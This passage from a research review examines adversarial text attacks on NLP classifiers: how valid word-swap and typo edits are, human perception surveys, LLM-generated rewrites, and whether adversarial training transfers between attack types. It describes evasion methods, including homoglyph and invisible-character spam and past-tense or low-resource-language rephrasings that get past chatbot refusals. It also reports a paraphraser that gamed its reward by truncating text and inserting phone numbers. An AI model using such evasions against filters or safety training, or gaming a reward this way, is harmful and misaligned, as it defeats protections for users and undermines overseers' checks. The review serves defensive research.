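Most of these attacks use a second model to check that an edit has kept the meaning, but an attack can fool this model as well as the target. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from textual entailment, in which an attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The target model correctly changed its answer, but the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the two sentences a similarity of 0.93. An attack that accepts any edit scoring above, say, 0.9 would wrongly count the target's new answer as an error.

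Morris tested whether the checkers detect changes in meaning by replacing at least three words with their opposites, which almost certainly changed the meaning, and counting how often the similarity score stayed above a given limit. Morris compared this rate with how often an ordinary synonym attack succeeded under the same limit. A good checker should accept many synonym swaps at a limit where it accepts few opposites.

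The Universal Sentence Encoder did better than BERTScore, another measure of similarity, in all nine comparisons. The synonym attack also succeeded more than twice as often as the attack with opposites. Its successes include any bad swaps that the checker let through, so Morris's suggestion that most reported adversarial examples may be genuine doesn't follow from the higher success rate. Swapping three words for opposites is also a crude way to change a meaning, whereas a synonym attack can change it with a single badly chosen word.

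Other checks are unreliable too. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common ways of finding replacement words all produced a large share of invalid ones. Methods based on the dictionary database WordNet ignored which sense of a word the sentence used, similarity limits often allowed invalid replacements, and a commonly used grammar checker missed most wrong verb endings. Xu and colleagues similarly found that a version of BERT trained to recognize acceptable sentences gave high scores to jumbled words.

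Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual swaps and combined their judgements with a probability calculation. They concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analyzed, which came from four methods, failed to preserve the meaning. This standard is demanding because each additional swap is another chance to fail. If 70% of swaps were acceptable, independently of one another, only 17% of texts with five swaps would contain no bad swap. But a review with a bad swap can still be recognizably positive or negative, so the share of altered texts that kept their original label may be much higher than 1–4%.

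### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest test of how readers see these texts, in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They noted that the researchers who invented the attacks had often checked them with fewer than ten people, or with none. They surveyed 378 people on nine word-swap attacks on film and service reviews, all against a smaller version of BERT.

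The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Participants saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time and in random order. They said whether each was positive or negative, how clear it was, whether it followed the rules of grammar, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.
2. They saw four more altered reviews, with the number of changed words, and tried to pick those words out.
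3. They compared the same four reviews with the originals and judged whether the edits had added errors or changed the meaning.

In the table, "Words found" is the share of altered words that participants identified when they knew how many there were. The last column is their rating of how well the text kept its meaning, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (fully).

| Attack | Labelled correctly | Suspected | Words found | Meaning kept |
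|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.47 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 2.11 |
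| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |

Participants disagreed with the official label on 28.1% of the altered reviews and 11.2% of the original ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE use a language model to find words that fit a gap in the text, and a word can fit perfectly while meaning the opposite of the original. Participants had more trouble finding these attacks' changes than those of any other attack except FGA, which was about level with BAE. But they labelled BAE's and CLARE's reviews correctly only 55.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. By contrast, reviews changed by Kuleshov, an earlier synonym attack, kept their labels, but participants found two-thirds of the changed words.

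FGA did fairly well at keeping the meaning and passing unnoticed, perhaps because it could change no more than 20% of the words. Other attacks could change up to 40% in this study, and reviews with more changes looked more suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately chose examples with many different amounts of change, so heavily altered reviews may have been more common in the survey than in the attacks' usual output.

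The survey probably overstates how suspicious ordinary readers would be, because participants read beforehand that a program might have replaced some of the words and then answered questions about every review. People reading reviews on a website get no such warning. However, participants spotted most of the alterations in texts of at most 50 words without seeing the originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues were surprised to find that people were more suspicious of reviews without grammatical errors (73.0%) than of reviews with them (44.6%), but this result looks like a mistake. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, the two percentages would be swapped. This would also explain why BERT-Attack seemed to have the fewest errors when participants saw its reviews alone but the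 most added errors when they saw the originals too, and why CLARE showed the opposite pattern. Readers probably do find bad grammar suspicious. They also found unclear text suspicious, and suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews they rated least clear but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

### Typos and synonyms

Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of the survey because people notice misspellings easily and a spell-checker can often undo them. Readers can often undo them too, because a typo usually leaves enough of the word to recognize. Someone who sees "mooP" in a news item will read "mood". But when an attack changes "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike", no misspelling reveals the change, and readers can't work out the original from the new words.

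The studies that checked labels fit this account. After Gil, Chai and colleagues' character flips, the share of toxic comments that people called toxic fell by about two percentage points, and HotFlip's flips had a similarly small effect on news topics. The nine word-swap attacks lowered the share of correct labels by 17 points. Jia and Liang's added sentences, supposedly the less careful kind of attack, lowered people's scores by only 3.4 points on AddOneSent. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact ranking, but people had checked the added sentences before the test, an advantage that most word swaps lacked.

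Misspelling words does not always preserve a sentence's meaning either. In Chen and colleagues' ratings, DeepWordBug's edits badly damaged the meaning of abusive posts. Readers can understand a familiar sentence with a few typos, but not one in which most of the important words are misspelled.

*PromptRobust* (2023) reports better results for small edits. The researchers attacked the instructions that people give to language models, and five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions with the originals. They judged at least 85% of the character-level, word-level and reworded instructions to have the same meaning. The researchers had tuned the word-level attacks to preserve meaning, so the result shows that careful settings can help. The volunteers did not judge whether the altered instructions looked suspicious.

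### Language models as writers and judges

Morris and colleagues expected attacks to improve as models got better at paraphrasing and measuring similarity. Language models have since made altered text much more fluent, but have been less successful at keeping its meaning.

Language models can supply better synonyms than a table of word vectors. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used a language model to pick the replacement words, and both people and GPT-4 rated the resulting examples as clearly more valid and natural than those of earlier attacks.

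A model that writes whole sentences has more freedom, and training it to fool a classifier puts that freedom to use. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started with an ordinary paraphrasing model and rewarded it for each successful attack:

*r* = max(0, min(*α*, *ηδV*))

*V* is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, *η* scales it and *α* caps the reward. *δ* is 1 if the paraphrase passes every automatic check (contradiction, similarity of meaning, acceptable English and length) and 0 otherwise.

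The model soon learned to earn the reward without paraphrasing. It cut sentences short, inserted phone numbers and wrote that a film "fails to fail". It also softened sentences with words such as "however" and "nonetheless", until Roth and colleagues banned this. Even one of the published successes is a poor paraphrase. The model rewrote a report that sales had fallen from 59.9 million euros as "from EUR 59", dropping the rest of the figure.

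Before training, the paraphraser fooled a classifier of financial news on 11.3% of the texts, with 48 attempts at each. After training, it succeeded on 88.1%. In a small human check, all the untrained model's successes kept the original label, but only 59% of the trained model's did. The strongest word-swap attack succeeded on 91.2% of texts, and 50% of its checked successes kept the label.

Multiplying the success rate by the share of kept labels puts real success at roughly 11% for the untrained model, 46% for the word-swap attack and 52% for the trained model. Much of the increase was therefore genuine. The trained model may have done better still, since it produced an average of 28 apparently successful versions of each text, and a person could choose one that kept the meaning. To improve on this, Roth and colleagues need better checks more than better English.

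Newer language models can rewrite texts and check the results without special training. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used one model to rewrite spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, and another to judge whether each rewrite was close enough to the original. Against GPT-4o, their stronger method's success rate ranged from 47% on spam emails to 97% on hateful posts. An earlier method, which gave a language model fixed instructions for making typos and swapping synonyms, succeeded at most about 1% of the time. Detectors that look for improbable wording missed nearly all the new texts, so they evidently read naturally.

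It is less clear how many of the rewrites still served the attacker's purpose. Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that many hateful and toxic posts had become milder, and that the judge had given high scores to some rewrites that had lost or changed part of the content. The high success rate on hate speech therefore can't be compared directly with the rate for edits that leave the insult intact.

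Word-swap attacks have also improved. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the texts from their 2026 attack that had fooled BERT and to indicate whether it fully understood them. The table includes Maheshwary and colleagues' 2020 attack for comparison.

| | Original texts labelled correctly | Altered texts labelled correctly, 2026 attack | Fully understood, 2020 attack | Fully understood, 2026 attack |
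|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 28.4% | 38.0% |
| News items | 89.4% | 87.4% | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.7% | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 32.2% | 68.0% |

On three of the four datasets, GPT-4o labelled the altered texts almost as well as the originals, which suggests that most of BERT's errors there were real. Human volunteers also labelled the newer attack's long film reviews more accurately than the 2020 attack's, of which they got only 64.4% right. But except on the long film reviews, GPT-4o fully understood only a minority of the altered texts. Without the same figure for the originals, it's hard to tell how much of the confusion the edits caused.

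The trade-off between success and quality has therefore eased for attacks on older models like BERT, but it returns for attacks on stronger models. Guo and colleagues' attack succeeded less often against GPT-4o mini even though it changed more of the words, and the altered reviews were less fluent and less similar to the originals.

An edit can also fool a language model used as the judge, because the judge is an NLU model too. If GPT-4o gives an altered review a new label, the edit may have changed the meaning or may only have fooled GPT-4o. On short film reviews, the volunteers agreed with the original label about as often as GPT-4o did, although the attack had been allowed more queries for the texts the volunteers saw. Their answers suggest that many of those edits probably did change the meaning, which GPT-4o's labels alone could not have shown.

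## Whether training on unrealistic attacks protects against realistic ones

An attack that no attacker would bother to use may still be useful to a defender. It matters less that angry users don't run HotFlip if training a filter on HotFlip's flips also helps it handle those users' misspellings.

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples together with their correct labels. In its full form, it looks for the parameters *θ* that solve

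min_θ 𝔼[max_δ *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)]

The inner part finds the permitted change *δ* that most raises the loss *L* on a text *x* with the correct label *y*. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower that loss, averaged over the training data. Every adjustment alters which changes raise the loss most, so the attack has to run again for each new batch of texts.

The speed of the attack therefore determines whether full adversarial training is practical. Jia and Liang considered it infeasible when only slow attacks are available. TextFooler, the synonym attack, takes about 0.7 seconds per text by one measurement. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on 108,000 items for up to 25 passes, which requires up to 2.7 million adversarial examples. Generating that many with TextFooler would take about three weeks.

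HotFlip is fast enough to use during training, especially without its beam search. Ebrahimi and colleagues computed the gradient once and made all the best-looking flips together, changing 20% of the characters. They left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to evaluate. Many other researchers save time by running an attack once, adding the results to the training data and training the model again.

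### Defending against a familiar attack

Jia and Liang ran AddSent on the SQuAD training set without the crowd workers' corrections, then retrained the single BiDAF model on the original and altered paragraphs. Its F1 score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on unaltered paragraphs fell only slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1.

They then moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used new fake answers, with Charles Babbage replacing Jeff Dean. Retraining raised the score against this version only from 34.3 to 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of answers. The test doesn't separate the effects of these two shortcuts, and training with varied positions and answers might have worked better. But it shows that a large gain against one attack can almost disappear after a trivial change to the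 attack.

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip with two other ways of generating training examples. One changed characters at random, and the other added noise to the characters' embeddings, producing numbers that don't correspond to any actual text.

| Training examples | Errors on unaltered news | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random edits | 8.60% | 95.63% |
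| With embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's flips helped most, though the attack still succeeded on more than two-thirds of items. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that the test attack was stronger than the one used in training because it used a beam search. After this training, the model also made about 47 fewer errors on 7,600 unaltered news items, an improvement that could partly be chance.

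The experiment shows that training on random typos protects poorly against HotFlip. A filter's owner needs to know whether training on HotFlip protects against typos, and Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test that.

Morris and colleagues found no clear benefit even against the same kind of attack. They ran TextFooler and their stricter version of it on 9,595 short film reviews. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and the stricter version produced 825. They added each set to the original training data and trained five BERT models per dataset from different random starting points. Neither set made the models significantly more robust, and TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews.

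This contradicts Jin and colleagues, who reported that training on TextFooler's examples helped. Morris and colleagues saw large differences in robustness between training runs, and suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model of each kind and been lucky. The result from Morris and colleagues is weaker evidence about the stricter examples, since 825 may have been too few.

### Training on misspellings, testing on synonyms

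Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They asked whether training on unrealistic examples, which are easier to produce, could replace training on realistic ones.

For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues used DeepWordBug, which misspells words, as the unrealistic attack, and TextFooler and PWWS, which substitute synonyms, as the realistic ones. A proofreading program removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one pass on ordinary texts and four on adversarial ones. The table gives the share of texts each model then classified correctly.

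| Texts | Adversarial training | Unaltered | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | None | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| News items | None | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
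| | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings always helped, but less than training on synonyms did. The PWWS column is the fairer comparison because neither training method used PWWS. In that column, training on DeepWordBug gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler gave. Against TextFooler attacks, it gave only 12% to 31%.

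Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the training to 20 passes, with about four times as many altered texts, but training on DeepWordBug's misspellings still protected less well than training on TextFooler. To find out why, they examined the classifier's internal representations of the texts. Both attacks moved a text in much the same direction, which would explain the partial protection. But DeepWordBug's examples clustered in a few places, while TextFooler's spread widely along the boundary between the two classes.

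The same team ran the experiment on two kinds of data other than text. For detecting traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), training on unrealistic examples raised accuracy under a realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, from as low as 0%. Both attacks worked mainly by changing the amount of data sent from one network port. For detecting malware, training on unrealistic examples left accuracy at about 76%, while training on realistic ones raised it to 95%. The two attacks changed the malware files in different ways. The results for text fall between these two. Training on unrealistic examples therefore seems to help to the extent that both attacks exploit the same weakness.

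The text experiment's main weakness is how it labels attacks as realistic or unrealistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues call synonym swaps realistic because these swaps are meant to satisfy Morris and colleagues' four constraints. But TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, often breaks those constraints, and Chen and colleagues think that real attackers misspell words. If Chen and colleagues are right, DeepWordBug, which misspells words, is the realistic attack, and the useful test would be to train a model on synonym swaps and attack it with misspellings, which Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't do.

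When TextFooler's word swaps turn a positive review into a negative one, the model still learns to label it positive during adversarial training. This may be why training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews by 3.2 points.

### Confidence that hides errors

A model can appear robust because the attack has lost its way. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this by altering only how confident a classifier was. A classifier computes a score *l* for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

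*P*(*c*) = exp(*l*_c / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ / *T*)

The temperature *T* is normally 1. A very small *T* raises the probability of the leading label to nearly 100% without changing which label leads. TextFooler's trial deletions then hardly change that probability, so TextFooler can't use them to identify which words matter.

Lowering a film-review classifier's temperature raised its accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 17.8% to 54.4%, although it didn't change the classifier's answer to any given text. Some methods of adversarial training had the same effect by accident. Most of the apparent robustness vanished when Raina and colleagues corrected the temperature before attacking. An attacker who reads only the final label wouldn't have noticed any difference.

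Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how confident their models were, although they tested them with two attacks that rely on probabilities. Their central finding still holds, because Raina and colleagues got a similar result on film reviews with a different model. Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings raised accuracy by 17.3 points under DeepWordBug, 5.7 under PWWS and 4.5 under TextFooler.

### Spam that reaches the phone

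In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked whether altered characters in spam text messages survive delivery to a phone. Invisible characters survived, as did homoglyphs (lookalike letters from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one), but control characters that reverse the order of the text did not.

Salman and colleagues trained BERT on spam altered with extra letters or invisible characters, then tested it on alterations it hadn't seen. It caught nearly as much spam altered by other misspellings, spacing changes and word swaps as a version trained on every attack. They conclude that protection carries over almost completely within a family of similar attacks. But BERT had already caught between 94% and 97% of that spam without adversarial training, so it had little room to improve.

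The homoglyph results are more informative. BERT originally caught 41.3% of spam that contained homoglyphs. It caught 99.5% after training on every attack, and 79.7% after training on only extra letters and invisible characters. Salman and colleagues treat the 79.7% as the clear failure because it is almost 20 points below the 99.5%. But training without homoglyphs still produced about two-thirds of the improvement that training on every attack did.

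Training BERT on every attack protected it but also raised the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flagged from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of all messages are spam, legitimate messages go from about 5% to 14% of everything flagged.

### Edits and added sentences in current models

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared training on small edits with training on added sentences. One of their models was a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. It was built on a small language model from 2025. The attacker either edited an irrelevant passage to make it rank first or inserted text into a passage. The first two columns of results show the average number of editing steps needed, with failures counted as 512. The other two show how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised a good passage's score, and how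 often inserting the search question made an irrelevant passage rank first.

| Adversarial training | Crude edits | HotFlip | Unrelated sentence | Question inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 21.1% | 3.1% |
| Crude edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 21.8% | 3.0% |
| Embedding noise | 168 | 76 | 20.1% | 3.3% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

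Here, training on HotFlip did protect models against simpler edits, but the benefit varied widely. It gave the reranker more than half as much protection as training on these crude edits directly. The share was about 80% for a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, and only 4% for a model that retrieves passages from a large collection.

Training the reranker on edits gave it almost no protection against inserted text, and training it on inserted text made it slightly more vulnerable to edits. A defender who trained it only on the kind of attack they thought realistic would therefore leave it open to the other. Combining the two kinds of training protected against both attacks and slightly improved ordinary search results. *destroR* (2025) tested models that read Bangla and also found that training on all its attacks together worked best. It reports some protection against attacks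 left out of training, but it can't show how much without results for models that weren't trained on any attacks.

The edits in this experiment are crude in form, but the attack searched extensively to find them. It tried up to 256 candidates per step, so 122 steps mean roughly 30,000 queries, far more than a person guessing at misspellings would make.

Tamber and colleagues also tested their reward models against exploits that nobody had designed, by using the models to train chatbots. Developers train chatbots to give answers that a reward model scores highly, and this training tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. When the reward model had undergone the combined adversarial training, a language model acting as judge preferred the resulting chatbot's answers 46% of the time and the ordinary chatbot's 43% or 40%, depending on a training setting. The advantage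 is small but statistically significant. This is some of the best evidence that training on artificial attacks can prepare a model for a different kind of pressure, although the pressure here came from a training process and not a person.

### Noise in place of text

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even HotFlip-style searches are often too slow to run throughout the training of a large language model. Developers can add noise to the embeddings instead. No attacker could type such an input, so this kind of attack is extremely unrealistic.

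Training on unrealistic attacks can still help against real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation by proving that, for linear models solving regression problems, training with larger noise lowers an upper limit on the error an attacker can cause by adding text. These models are much simpler than a chatbot, so the proof supports the idea but doesn't show how far it extends to one.

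The protection has surprising gaps. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot may refuse a harmful request disguised using an elaborate search, yet answer the same request in the past tense or in a less common language. The paper argues that adversarial training covers the area around each training example thoroughly but includes too few kinds of example, so a past-tense request lies too far from any of them.

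Their remedy is to generate more varied requests. They took harmful answers and, for each type of harm, used a language model to write 1,000 requests that might have led to them. They kept the 16 most effective and added embedding noise to those during training. The resulting models resisted attacks considerably better than models from earlier methods. The noise was as unrealistic as before, so the improvement seems to have come from the wider range of natural text. However, someone attacking a chatbot, unlike someone attacking a classifier, doesn't have to preserve the meaning of a particular text, because a chatbot should refuse any harmful request.

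### Testing on real evasions

None of these studies tested a hardened model on messages that real people had altered to get past a filter. A better experiment would start by collecting such messages, for instance from users' reports of abuse that a filter had missed. Researchers would then train each copy of a filter on a different kind of attack: HotFlip's flips, random misspellings, synonym swaps, added sentences or earlier real evasions. Each of these copies would get the same number of examples, and one more copy would get no adversarial training. Researchers would repeat each training run several times, because Morris and colleagues found large differences between runs. They would set every copy to flag the same share of legitimate messages, so that none could catch more evasions just by flagging more messages overall.

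The first stage would run each copy on evasions collected after the training data. In the second, people would try to get new messages past each copy, seeing only whether a message got through. The second stage matters because attackers adapt, and a filter may have learned only a shortcut comparable to ignoring the last sentence.

If the copy trained on HotFlip caught more evasions than the untrained one in both stages, HotFlip would be useful to defenders even if no attacker used it. Comparing that copy with the one trained on real evasions would show how useful. If a few hundred real messages protected a filter better than any number of artificial ones, artificial attacks would be useful mainly for new filters, whose owners have no real evasions to train on yet.
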